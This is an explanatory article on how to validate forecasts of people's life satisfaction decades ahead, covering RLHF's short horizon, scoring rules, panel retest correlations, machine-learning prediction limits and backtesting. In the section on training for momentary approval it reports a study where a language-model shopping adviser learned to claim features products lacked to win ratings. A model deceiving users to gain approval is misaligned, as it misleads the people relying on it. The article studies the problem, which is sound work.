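# Validating forecasts of human wellbeing that take decades to check

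## Predicting how people's lives will go, and why the answer comes late

Long-range forecasts of wellbeing predict how well people's lives will be going for them years or decades from now. Researchers mostly measure wellbeing through surveys that ask people how satisfied they are, all things considered, with their life as a whole these days. The answer, usually a number from 0 to 10, is the person's life satisfaction. The direct way to validate a forecast of life satisfaction, or find out how far it deserves trust, is to wait and compare it with the answer the person later gives.

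Suppose that in 2026 a model forecasts that a 30-year-old woman will rate her wellbeing at 7 when she is 60. The forecast origin is 2026, so the model may not use information from later years. The horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome, is thirty years. The ground truth, the observed outcome used to score the forecast, will be her rating in 2056. She may also give ratings at 31, 35 and 40, and the model may predict all of those well. The central question is whether accuracy in a few such years justifies trusting the model's forecasts over decades.

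Estimates of how satisfied somebody is today are far easier to check. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models estimated how satisfied people in 64 countries were, based on descriptions of each person. The researchers could score every estimate immediately because a survey had already recorded the answers, but no answers exist yet for a forecast about 2056.

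Many people would use a thirty-year forecast of wellbeing if they could trust it. Someone might consult one when weighing a career against a move back home. Governments could use one to plan pensions and health care for people who will be old by then. AI developers have a newer reason to want such forecasts, because people now bring chatbots their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Whether the chatbot's advice was good depends on what happens long after the conversation ends.

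### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard proposed building machines around predictions of human happiness as early as 2001, in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more capable machines as their values, so that human happiness would reward a behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and use those predictions as values too.

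In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard wanted machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, partly to stop them from causing later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. Hibbard expected this weighting to lead them to simulate the conditions that make people happy in the long run. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which behaviour to repeat. It usually discounts the future by multiplying a reward t years ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Happiness thirty years away counts for about 4% of happiness today if γ is 0.9, and about 74% if γ is 0.99.

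A year later, Hibbard (2005) made the target more exact in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, asking for long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He drew on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's observation that people who chase pleasure tend not to find happiness. Hibbard thought such people give the short term too much weight and have inaccurate models of what makes them happy in the long term.

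In Hibbard's scheme, a simulation model learns by predicting what the senses will report and checking each prediction when the report comes in. Checking a prediction about the next second of vision takes a second, but checking one about a woman's satisfaction at 60 means waiting until she is 60. Hibbard thought that processes trained on short-term accuracy might supply useful input to longer-term predictions, which is plausible, but nothing in the scheme tests whether the longer predictions are right. This matters more when the machine weights the long term heavily, because at γ = 0.99 a large part of its motive depends on a number that no one has checked. Hibbard's 2005 essay does acknowledge that minds, like the weather, are unstable systems that can be predicted only so far, however large the computer, and that an accurate model of the human world would take a long time to learn.

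### Training on momentary approval

Today's chatbots are trained on a much shorter horizon than Hibbard had in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick which of two responses they prefer, and training then makes responses of that sort more likely. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google Research and Google DeepMind, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object to the method's assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They call the resulting neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia". They list areas where users' immediate preferences and long-term benefit could differ, including thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and people's sense of running their own lives.

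Anderson and colleagues give an everyday example. A user keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is defensible and would get a good rating. But over several weeks the replies delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of individual replies don't measure the harm of that delay.

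Denton and colleagues synthesize other people's research, and they note that training is only one cause of the harms they describe. *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows more directly that approval and benefit can move in opposite directions. They trained small language models as shopping advisers, with a larger model playing both customer and judge. An adviser scored a utility of −1 when the customer bought something that failed their requirement, 0 when they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the best price. When the judge rated the conversation straight away, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, eventually below zero. The adviser had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, utility rose. Restaurant and course advice gave the same pattern.

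This is Hibbard's simulation idea on a small scale. The simulation ignores what the adviser said, so the adviser gains nothing by predicting a rosy future. That removes an incentive to deceive, but it doesn't ensure that the simulated future is correct. Liang and colleagues could check this because they had the table of product features, but there is no equivalent table for 2056.

Denton and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about real long-term outcomes is seldom used in training. Diary studies and panels (surveys that return to the same people repeatedly) are hard to run at the scale of model training. When a panel does find a change in someone's life, researchers struggle to trace it to a particular behaviour of the model, because the chatbot was one influence among many. The finding also usually appears after developers have built the model, too late to shape its objectives,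 training data or tests. Recommender systems are a cautionary example, because platforms that had optimised for clicks later moved to "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which can increase while users' lives get worse.

Much of this work also uses "long-term" to describe fairly short periods. Anderson and colleagues define long-horizon outcomes as effects that appear over days, weeks or longer, and propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. These follow-ups would be a real improvement on ratings of single replies, but would still leave nearly all of the thirty years unobserved.

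### A person, an average, an effect

A forecast about wellbeing in 2056 may be about one person, the average of a population, or the effect of a particular action. Success at forecasting one of these is weak evidence of success at forecasting another.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast individual lives over an average of 23 years. They used records from 1984 to 2020 for about 65,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They rewrote each life as a list of events, cut the list off at some point, and had the model continue it. The model's lists of jobs, marriages, births and illnesses needed about eight edits to match the real ones, while those from the other neural networks in the comparison needed twenty or more. The model does not forecast life satisfaction and only fills in satisfaction scores for a life whose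 events it already has. It also produces a single future per person, without a trustworthy estimate of how probable that future is. Liu and colleagues want this gap closed before anyone applies such a model to individuals.

An average is easier to predict than an individual's wellbeing in one way, because individual errors cancel. If a model's errors have a typical size of 2 points and are independent of one another, the error in the average of 10,000 people is about 2/√10,000, or 0.02 points. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel, so an unforeseen economic depression that takes half a point off everyone's satisfaction takes half a point off the average, however large the sample. Planners accept this risk even at very long range. US Social Security policy, as Hibbard noted, rests on 75-year projections.

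The effect of an action is harder to forecast than either, since it is the difference between two lives, only one of which takes place. Suppose a model forecasts that moving to another city will add half a point to the woman's satisfaction at 60. She moves, and in 2056 she answers 7. Her answer can't confirm the forecast, because nobody will ever know what she would have answered had she stayed. A model may even forecast everyone's satisfaction correctly and still be wrong about the effect of moving. If it forecasts 7 for people who move and 6 for people who stay, and both forecasts come true, moving may have done nothing, because the people who moved might have been happier than the others wherever they lived.

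Researchers get around this by comparing groups. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a treatment group gave up AI for a period. Two weeks after that period ended, 233 of them and 209 people from a control group answered another survey. The reduction in loneliness had persisted. Differences in how competent and autonomous people felt were not significant at the end of the abstinence but had emerged by the follow-up. The estimated effect of giving up AI therefore depended on when researchers measured it, even over two weeks.

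### How to score a forecast

Meteorologists have done much of the thinking about how to score forecasts, because they find out every day whether theirs were right. Most of the definitions below follow *Forecast verification*, a reference site by weather scientists.

**Squared error** is the difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself. If the model forecasts 7 and the woman answers 5, the error is 2 and the squared error is 4. A miss of 1 point gives a squared error of 1 and a miss of 3 points gives 9, so large misses count much more heavily than small ones. The average over many people is the mean squared error. Squared error also works for probabilities, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

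**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of answering 7 or more at age 60, and about 70 of them do, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, it was overconfident. The site calls this property "reliability", a word survey researchers use for the quality of a measurement.

**Discrimination** is how far forecasts separate people whose lives turn out differently. Of 200 people, let 100 end up at 7 or more. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. Another model gives half of them 80% and the other half 20%, and 80 people in the one group and 20 in the other reach 7. That model is just as well calibrated, and it discriminates. Its mean squared error is 0.16, against 0.25 for the model that says 50% to all. (Forecasters often call this "resolution";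 the site keeps the two words apart, according to whether one sorts the cases by forecast or by outcome.)

**Skill** is accuracy beyond that of a simple benchmark. A common benchmark is the persistence forecast, which predicts no change from today's value. If persistence has a mean squared error of 2.5 and the model has 2.0, the model's skill is 1 − 2.0/2.5 = 0.2, meaning its error is a fifth lower than the benchmark's. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The site's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost never useful despite being almost always correct. Every skill figure for life satisfaction depends on which benchmark is fair and how much of the error is noise in the survey answers.

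### What the delay does

All of these scores require outcomes, which are scarce at long horizons. Even a one-year follow-up can lose most of its participants. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with artificial characters, and only 439 (37.1%) replied when contacted again about a year later. Nearly 60% of the original participants could not be reached because they had left the recruitment platform. People who had reported lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, so the remaining sample also differed from the original. A statistical correction helped, but it cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

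That loss occurred in one year. Established panels keep far more of their members, but small losses compound. A panel that loses 5% of its remaining members each year has about 21% of its original members after thirty years. Starting with a huge sample solves only part of the problem. Ten thousand forecasts made in 2026 would yield thousands of answers in 2056, but all of them would come from the same thirty years of history, with the same recessions and inventions.

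The model also changes during the wait. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier sustained use went with lower wellbeing, but they could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models between their two surveys, so they cannot tie the result to a particular version. Anderson and colleagues recommend that developers rerun the same wellbeing tests after every major update. This is sensible for behaviour that shows at once, such as how readily a model endorses a bad plan, but it does not help with the woman's answer at 60, because each new model needs its own thirty-year wait. If a developer releases one model a year, the 2026 model will get its first thirty-year score in 2056, decades after anyone stopped using it, and no later model will have one yet.

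Without scores, mistakes also go uncorrected. *Forecast verification* gives an invented example of daily forecasts in which a forecaster predicts rain on 120 days of the year and it rains on 105. One year is enough to show that the forecaster predicts rain too often, and the forecaster can correct this the next year. If a model overestimates everyone's satisfaction at age 60 by half a point, the error can continue undetected for thirty years while people make decisions based on its forecasts. A successor trained on the same data may well repeat the error.

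Developers keep training models while wellbeing outcomes are still unknown. Anderson and colleagues explain that because these outcomes are late and hard to observe, developers substitute signals that arrive quickly and in bulk, such as engagement or how helpful a reply seemed. A model that forecasts people's lives would then be corrected steadily for how well they received its forecasts, but hardly at all for whether the forecasts came true.

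## How predictable later wellbeing has proved

A forecast that accounts for 15% of the differences in people's later life satisfaction may be a failure or close to the best possible. To tell which, it helps to know two other scores: the best any forecast could get given how noisy people's answers usually are, and the score from predicting that each person will repeat today's answer or give the average one.

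Researchers mostly report these scores as R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. R² is a skill score that compares a forecast with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

### The noise ceiling

Someone who rates their life satisfaction as 7 today might answer 8 an hour later, even if nothing in their life has changed. Measurement reliability is the share of variance in survey answers that reflects people's real levels rather than such noise. According to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, the psychologists Lucas and Donnellan estimated an average reliability of 0.72 for single questions about life satisfaction in four large national surveys.

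If answers have a reliability of 0.7, people's real levels account for 70% of the variance in those answers and noise accounts for the other 30%. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's real level in 2056 could not achieve an R² above 0.70 against the answers given that year. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* (Bertoni and Corazzini, 2018) used answers from the German Socio-Economic Panel with a standard deviation of 1.77 points, which is a variance of about 3.1. Noise would make up 0.94 of that variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.97, so the perfect forecaster would typically miss by about a point. If a model forecasts 7 for the woman at 60 and she answers 6, the forecast may still have matched her real level exactly.

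A forecaster who predicts a person's later answer from a single earlier one has to deal with noise in both. Even if nobody's real level of satisfaction ever changed, two answers from the same person, years apart, would correlate at only 0.7, and the first would predict the second with an R² of 0.7², or 0.49. Much of the apparent change in people's satisfaction is therefore noise.

Anyone planning a validation study can raise the ceiling by measuring the outcome more reliably. If the woman's real level holds steady from 59 to 61, the average of her three yearly answers has a reliability of (3 × 0.7)/(1 + 2 × 0.7), or about 0.88, compared with 0.7 for a single answer. Asking several questions at each interview has a similar effect.

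### "No change" against the average

Over long horizons, the persistence forecast of "no change" is a very weak minimum for a model to beat.

Let r be the correlation between today's answers and the later ones, and assume that the average and spread of answers stay the same. The error of a "no change" forecast is the difference between the two answers, so its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the answers. Its R² is therefore 1 − 2(1 − r), or 2r − 1. One study found a correlation of 0.66 over six years, which gives an R² of 0.32.

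A shrunken forecast does better than "no change" with the same information about the person. People who answer 10 today are often having a good day or a good year, and their later answers are lower on average, while people who answer 2 tend to move up. The shrunken forecast allows for this by predicting the average plus r times the person's distance from it. If the average is 6.75 and the woman answers 9 today, "no change" predicts 9, while the shrunken forecast for six years ahead predicts 6.75 + 0.66 × 2.25, or about 8.2. Its R² is r², here 0.44.

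When r falls below 0.5, the R² of "no change" becomes negative, and predicting the average for everyone is more accurate. A model can then look skilful against the "no change" benchmark without distinguishing between any two people. At a correlation of 0.30, the squared error of "no change" is 1.4 times the variance, while that of the average equals the variance. A model that predicted the average for everyone would therefore have a squared error 29% lower than that of "no change" (1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 0.29).

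The shrunken forecast is the fairer benchmark for horizons beyond a few years. It needs a value for r, which must be estimated from people whose later answers had already been collected when the forecast was made. Such people are hard to find for a thirty-year horizon.

### What retests show

Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, gave 4,999 residents of Leipzig the same five-statement questionnaire twice, about six years apart. The two scores correlated at 0.66. In Bertoni and Corazzini's German sample, answers to a single question five years apart correlated at only 0.45. The longest of these studies is *The stability of life satisfaction in a 15-year follow-up of adult Finns* (Koivumaa-Honkanen, Kaprio and colleagues, 2005), which followed 9,679 twins who were healthy and aged 18 to 45 at the start, and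 asked them four questions in 1975, 1981 and 1990.

| Study | Years apart | Correlation | R² of "no change" | R² of shrunken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoni and Corazzini | 5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hinz and colleagues | 6 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues, 1975–81 | 6 | 0.38 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues, 1981–90 | 9 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
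| Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues, 1975–90 | 15 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

(The R² columns follow from the correlations by the two formulas above.)

Correlations at five or six years differ more between studies than the Finnish correlation falls between six years and fifteen. Part of the reason is noise. In Leipzig, each of the five statements had a six-year correlation between 0.52 and 0.56, while their sum reached 0.66. The participants' ages also matter. They averaged 57 in Leipzig and 28 in Finland, and in both studies wellbeing was least stable among the youngest adults. Among Finns aged 18 to 25 in 1975, the fifteen-year correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.36 for those aged 36 to 45. This is a problem for the most interesting long-range forecasts, which are about young people.

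The Leipzig figure is also based only on people who gave a second score. About half of the original 10,000 did not, and they had been somewhat less satisfied at the start.

Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues also sorted the twins into satisfied, intermediate and dissatisfied groups. After fifteen years, 56% were in the same group as before. About 48% would have matched even if the 1990 answers had been unrelated to the 1975 answers, because most people were in the intermediate group in each year. Of those who were dissatisfied in 1975, 31% were dissatisfied in 1990, compared with 7% of those who had been satisfied. A correlation of 0.30 is of little use for predicting one person's score, but the 1975 answers still identified a group at four times the risk of later dissatisfaction.

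Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Change and stability*, used a Norwegian health survey to follow 14,531 people over about twenty years. The participants were 20 to 39 in the mid-1980s and answered the same question in three survey rounds, the last in 2006–08. The researchers classed about 20% as stable and more than 70% as fluctuating. Another 9% of the younger group and 6% of the older had changed lastingly, by at least two standard deviations. These shares depend heavily on the definitions. An earlier German study, which they cite, classed 61% as stable by a different rule.

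The share of Norwegian men who were very satisfied also changed, falling from 19% in the 1980s to 11% in the mid-1990s, after years of high unemployment, and recovering to 18% by 2006–08. Someone who had forecast "no change" and checked only at the end would have missed the fall and concluded that the forecast was right.

None of these studies reaches thirty years. Hinz and colleagues mention a study with gaps of up to 29 years and a correlation of 0.25, but its researchers used a single question at the start and a five-statement scale at the end, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in correlation came from time and how much from the change of questionnaire.

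### A stable part, a slow part and a momentary part

Whether one answer today helps predict wellbeing thirty years later depends on why the correlations fall. Psychologists often study this with Kenny and Zautra's STARTS model, whose equations appear in *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research*. Its simplest form splits each answer into an average and three other parts.

The stable part is a difference between people, such as a cheerful temperament, that is the same at every interview. The slow part, which might reflect a good marriage or a chronic illness, carries over from year to year but fades. Each year a fraction φ of it remains, and new events add to it. The momentary part is gone by the next interview. It includes noise in the answer and, in a yearly survey with one question, real but brief ups and downs, such as a miserable month. A long-range forecaster can't predict the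 noise or the brief changes.

If the stable part makes up a share s of the variance and the slow part a share a, answers k years apart correlate at s + aφᵏ. For illustration, if s and a are both 0.35 and φ is 0.8, the correlation is 0.63 after one year, 0.46 after five, 0.36 after fifteen and 0.35 after thirty. Under these assumptions, a forecast from today's answer would be about as good at thirty years as at fifteen, because by fifteen years it would rest almost entirely on the stable part.

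If no part of wellbeing is stable, the correlation between earlier and later measurements keeps falling towards zero as the gap between them grows. Replication Index's *open soep no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a post on a psychology blog, explains that three rounds of a survey are too few to separate lasting differences between people from changing ones. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, instead fitted a model that separates the two to retest correlations from many studies at once. According to Replication Index, they attributed about 70% of the reliable variance in personality to lasting differences. There is no reason to assume that this figure also holds for life satisfaction.

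The Finnish correlations show what is at stake. Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues summarise their data with a yearly correlation of 0.92. Compounded over fifteen years that gives 0.29, close to the 0.30 they observed, but over six years it gives 0.61, far above the observed 0.38. So a single fading process without noise does not fit. Two other versions of the model do fit both figures. One has noise and a slow part that keeps 97.4% of itself each year, with nothing stable. The other has a stable share of 0.28 and a slow part that keeps about 84%. Continued to thirty years, the first gives a correlation of 0.20 and the second 0.28, or an R² of 0.04 against 0.08. Today's answer would be worth twice as much in one case as in the other, and fifteen years of data on nearly ten thousand people leave the matter open. (Both versions are simplifications, since they ignore the way stability rises with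 age.)

### 484 outcomes at age 15

Forecasters usually know more about people than one old answer, so they might hope that machine learning applied to thousands of facts about each person's life would predict much better than the simple benchmarks.

The best-known test of how well later wellbeing can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, using survey data collected starting at birth. No team's predictions were close to accurate. The best entries only modestly beat a regression that used four variables chosen by an expert in the field.

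Six outcomes are a small sample and might have been unrepresentative, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 from the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). The survey, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000 and oversamples those whose parents were unmarried. Interviewers spoke to parents, carers and teachers, and to the children from age 9. Cantrell and colleagues turned all the data collected up to age 9 into more than 15,000 variables and used them to predict the answers at age 15.

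They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With that many models, some will score well by luck, so they split the families into five groups and held out each group in turn. They picked the best model using only the other four groups, then scored it on the held-out group.

The median R² across outcomes was 0.03. R² was zero or below for 31% of outcomes, meaning the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable: whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53).

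Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winning model with a regression on the single variable that had the strongest linear relation to the outcome. They define skill as the difference between the two R² values, whereas weather forecasters use a ratio. The median skill was 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth. For 31% of all outcomes, the one-variable regression predicted better. Skill was 0.29 for height, but the simple regression matched the machine-learning model once the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9.

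The outcomes closest to wellbeing did about as badly as the rest:

| Outcome at the child's age 15 | R² of winning model | R² of one-variable benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer's satisfaction with own life | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Child unhappy, sad or depressed, according to the carer | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Child's own answers on a depression scale | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Child's own answers on a happiness scale | 0.03 | −0.01 |

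The 0.15 for carers is the most useful figure here because it comes from adults rating their own lives. It is almost the same as the 0.14 that the Finnish correlation of 0.38, once squared, implies for a prediction based only on a person's answer from six years earlier. If the carers' answers are about as reliable as those in the national panels, 0.15 is also roughly a fifth of the noise ceiling.

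These results are provisional and come from half of the data, 2,121 families. Cantrell and colleagues have kept the other half untouched so that they can repeat the whole procedure on it once, after reviewers have commented. The results are unlikely to change much, because for all five outcomes that both projects predicted, the Challenge's winning score falls within the new score's margin of error.

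In one respect the test was easier than real forecasting. The models were trained on data from children who turned 15 at the same time as the children used to score them. A real forecast would use a model trained on an earlier generation, and its accuracy would depend on the same relations still holding.

### What more information buys

Predicting somebody's satisfaction in the same year should be easier, because nothing unforeseen can happen in between. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Machine Learning in the Prediction of Human Wellbeing*, with more than a million respondents in Germany, the UK and the US. Studies of this kind rarely reach an R² above 0.15 with the usual variables, such as age, income, health and marital status. Adding everything else in the surveys, around 450 variables in the German and British ones, roughly doubled the R². The machine-learning methods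 beat ordinary regression, but they improved predictions much less than the extra variables did, and their R² levelled off at about 0.30.

Oparina and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, call this an upper bound on how well survey data can predict wellbeing, but it applies only to the surveys and methods they used. They left out questions too close to the outcome, such as satisfaction with one's job or mental health. They estimate that 0.30 is about half of the variance that is predictable once noise is excluded.

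A long-range forecast could therefore get the events of a person's life right and still misjudge how satisfied they are with it. Suppose a model could foresee every fact that such a survey would record about the woman in 2056, including her income, marriage, friends and health. On this evidence, it would still account for only about 30% of the differences in how people like her rate their lives.

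Pelt, Habets and colleagues (2023), in *Building machine learning prediction models for wellbeing using predictors from the exposome*, used the Netherlands Twin Register, which has collected data since 1991, and reached an R² of 0.70 on people the model had not seen. Their predictors were reports by the participants and their parents, from childhood to adulthood. The strongest included optimism, personality, social support and earlier wellbeing. Optimism and earlier wellbeing are closely related to the outcome, and Oparina and colleagues excluded or did not have variables of this kind, so the Dutch result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Because the predictors span so many ages, the 0.70 also doesn't measure how predictable wellbeing is over any particular horizon. The result shows that people's reports about their inner lives carry a great deal of information about their wellbeing,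 but not that anyone could have had that information thirty years ahead.

The same study tested two sources of data that would be available very early. Genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants, gave an R² of 0.008. Official data on the neighbourhoods where people lived gave an R² of −0.006.

### People's own forecasts

People may be the best-informed forecasters of their own satisfaction, because they know about things like a shaky marriage or a plan to change careers. Data from the German Socio-Economic Panel made it possible to check their forecasts. Every year from 1991 to 2004, and in some later years, participants reported both how satisfied they were and how satisfied they expected to be in five years.

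Bertoni and Corazzini compared 75,231 forecasts that 13,431 people made of their own wellbeing with the answers those people gave five years later. On average, people ended up 0.24 points below their forecast, a small bias, but individual errors were large, with a standard deviation of 2.00 points. Only 26% of the forecasts were exactly right.

Those figures give people's forecasts of their own satisfaction a mean squared error of 2.00² + 0.24², or about 4.1. The simple benchmarks would all have been more accurate. Based on the spread of answers in neighbouring years, the error would have been about 3.4 for "no change", 3.1 for predicting the average of 6.75 for everyone, and 2.5 for the shrunken forecast.

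This is partly because people's forecasts were too spread out, but the forecasts also seem to have contained little foresight. They correlated at 0.68 with people's satisfaction at the time and at about 0.42 (again calculated from the published figures) with their later satisfaction. Current satisfaction alone correlated at 0.45 with later satisfaction, so any private knowledge people had about their futures did not make their forecasts a better predictor than their current satisfaction.

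| Group | Fell short of own forecast | Exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 31% |
| Under 43 | 50% | 25% |
| 43 or older | 36% | 38% |
| Answered 3 when forecasting | 28% | 55% |
| Answered 9 when forecasting | 57% | 18% |
| Employed full-time, later had a spell of unemployment | 52% | 28% |
| Employed full-time, no unemployment | 44% | 29% |
| Married, later widowed | 43% | 36% |
| Married, not widowed | 41% | 33% |

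The rows for people who answered 3 and 9 show how forecasts go wrong without shrinkage. People who were very satisfied expected to stay so, and people who were very dissatisfied recovered more than they expected. The economist Hannes Schwandt, whose work on the same panel Bertoni and Corazzini summarise, found that young adults expect their satisfaction to rise and old people expect theirs to fall, but neither change happens.

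Life events only partly explain why people missed their forecasts. People who lost a job fell short of their forecasts more often than those who kept one, but 44% of those who kept their jobs also fell short. Losing a husband or wife surely matters, but widowed people fell short only slightly more often than others, and they also exceeded their forecasts slightly more often. Bertoni and Corazzini suspect that some had already lowered their expectations when they made the forecast.

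People also misjudge how long a change will affect them. In earlier work, Odermatt and Stutzer found such errors around marriage, unemployment, widowhood and disability. These arose partly because people did not foresee how much they would adapt. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2022) found that people who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but by less than they had predicted. The error was concentrated among buyers who cared a lot about income, success and possessions. A model trained on what people say will make them happy would reproduce such errors.

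### Is the future unknowable, or are the data poor?

All these scores may be low because lives are partly unpredictable in principle, or because today's surveys and methods are not yet good enough.

Lundberg and colleagues state the first reading most fully in a 2024 paper on the origins of unpredictability, which Cantrell and colleagues draw on. Small differences between people can widen over the years, and "consequential intervening events" can occur after the last interview. For example, a questionnaire in 2026 can't record a car accident in 2041. Longer forecasts allow more time for both.

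A model's expected squared error has two components: the error that would remain even if the modeller made the best possible use of the available data, and the extra error from not having learned to do so. Better methods and larger samples reduce only the second. The first, called irreducible error, is fixed only for the information available at a certain date. A survey that asked better questions might lower it, and much of the disagreement is about how far it could fall with better information.

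The Challenge seems to favour the first reading. If hundreds of researchers and then millions of trained models all reach about the same accuracy, a cleverer algorithm probably won't predict much better from the same data. But simple models doing as well as complex ones is weaker evidence than it looks. With only about 1,700 families to train on at a time and more than 15,000 variables, Cantrell and colleagues' complex models would be unlikely to beat simple ones even if the data contained subtle patterns. Larger samples should help, though Cantrell and colleagues expect diminishing returns. They also tested only well-established methods, and leave open how well newer ones, such as language models trained on life histories, would do.

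The better evidence for the second reading is that predictability depends on what researchers ask. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 Dutch study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than official records on far more people, largely because the survey had asked whether people intended to have children. The Twin Register result supports the same conclusion. Noise in the outcome also makes prediction harder. In the American data, scales that combine several questions had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes.

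Both readings are probably right to some degree, though nobody has measured how much each contributes for life satisfaction. Over six years, better questions might well close much of the gap to the ceiling. Over thirty, the first reading carries more weight, because most of the events that will matter have not happened yet. A good forecast should therefore stay closer to the average and have a wide margin of error. Suppose the woman answers 9 today and, generously, that the Finnish fifteen-year correlation of 0.30 still holds after thirty. Her forecast, shrunk toward the average, is 7.4, with a typical error of 1.7 points. Without any information about her, the forecast would be 6.75, with a typical error of 1.8. A developer who offered her a 7, give or take half a point, would be claiming more precision than the noise in her own answer allows.

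## Testing forecasts on the lives of earlier generations

If a woman is 30 in 2026, no one can check a forecast of her life satisfaction at 60 until 2056. But the German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed people every year since 1984, and some of them were 30 in 1994 and 60 in 2024. In a backtest, a modeller can use only the data available in 1994 to forecast how satisfied those people would be at 60, then compare the forecasts with the answers they gave.

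A backtest is the closest anyone can get today to a real score for a long-range forecast. But the later data already exist, and traces of them can reach the model in ways that are hard to spot. This problem, which researchers call leakage, can easily inflate the score by accident.

### How a backtest works

For a horizon of ten years, a backtest on the German panel could run like this:

1. Fix a forecast origin, say the end of 2004.
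2. Remove everything that nobody could have known by then. That includes later interviews, but also anything calculated from them, such as an income for 2003 that somebody filled in using the answer from 2005.
3. Train the model on outcomes that had already arrived. The latest usable examples pair what people reported in 1994 with their satisfaction in 2004.
4. Forecast satisfaction in 2014 for everyone interviewed in 2004.
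5. Score the forecasts against the 2014 answers, and score the simple benchmarks on the same people, using only data up to 2004 to set up the shrunken forecast.
6. Move the origin to 2005 and repeat, until the outcomes run out.

Step 3 makes long horizons hard to test. A model that forecasts ten years ahead needs at least twenty years of data, ten to provide one complete example to learn from and another ten to check its next forecast. A thirty-year horizon needs at least sixty.

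Testing a forecast on people who were 30 in 1994 is a weaker test than it seems, because the panel was then only ten years old and contained no thirty-year outcomes. A modeller at the time would have had to extend ten-year patterns to thirty years, or chain one-year predictions together, which lets errors build up. A modeller in 2026 can train on real thirty-year outcomes, but no backtest on this panel can yet show how well that works.

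### How much history there is

The German panel has included a question about life satisfaction from the start. Britain has two older studies, one following people born in a single week of 1958 and the other following people born in a single week of 1970. The 1958 study first included a life satisfaction question in 1991, when its members were 33, and the 1970 study in 1996, when its members were 26.

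The British studies begin much earlier in people's lives. At age 11, children in the 1958 cohort wrote essays imagining themselves at 25. *Big Data Meets Long Data* (Kern, 2019) describes a project that transcribed about 10,500 of these essays and used their language to predict health, physical activity, social mobility and cognitive functioning over five decades. The conference abstract gives no accuracy figures, but essays written in 1969 have an advantage over a 50-year-old's account of their childhood because hindsight can't have shaped them. Researchers could also use the essays to forecast adult life satisfaction, but they would lack the most useful benchmark, since nobody had asked the children how satisfied they were.

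A study of people who are all the same age also has no older participants whose data could train a forecast. In 2000, when the 1970 cohort was 30, the 1958 cohort had reached only 42. A modeller who trained on the older cohort and forecast for the younger one from the same age could therefore look at most twelve years ahead without using data from after the forecast date. The German panel avoids this problem because it includes adults of all ages.

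Even there, forty years is not much. With yearly answers from 1984 to 2024, the possibilities are:

| Horizon | Origins with a known outcome | Of these, origins with a full-length training example | Periods that do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36 | 31 | 8 |
| 10 years | 31 | 21 | 4 |
| 20 years | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 years | 11 | 0 | 1 |

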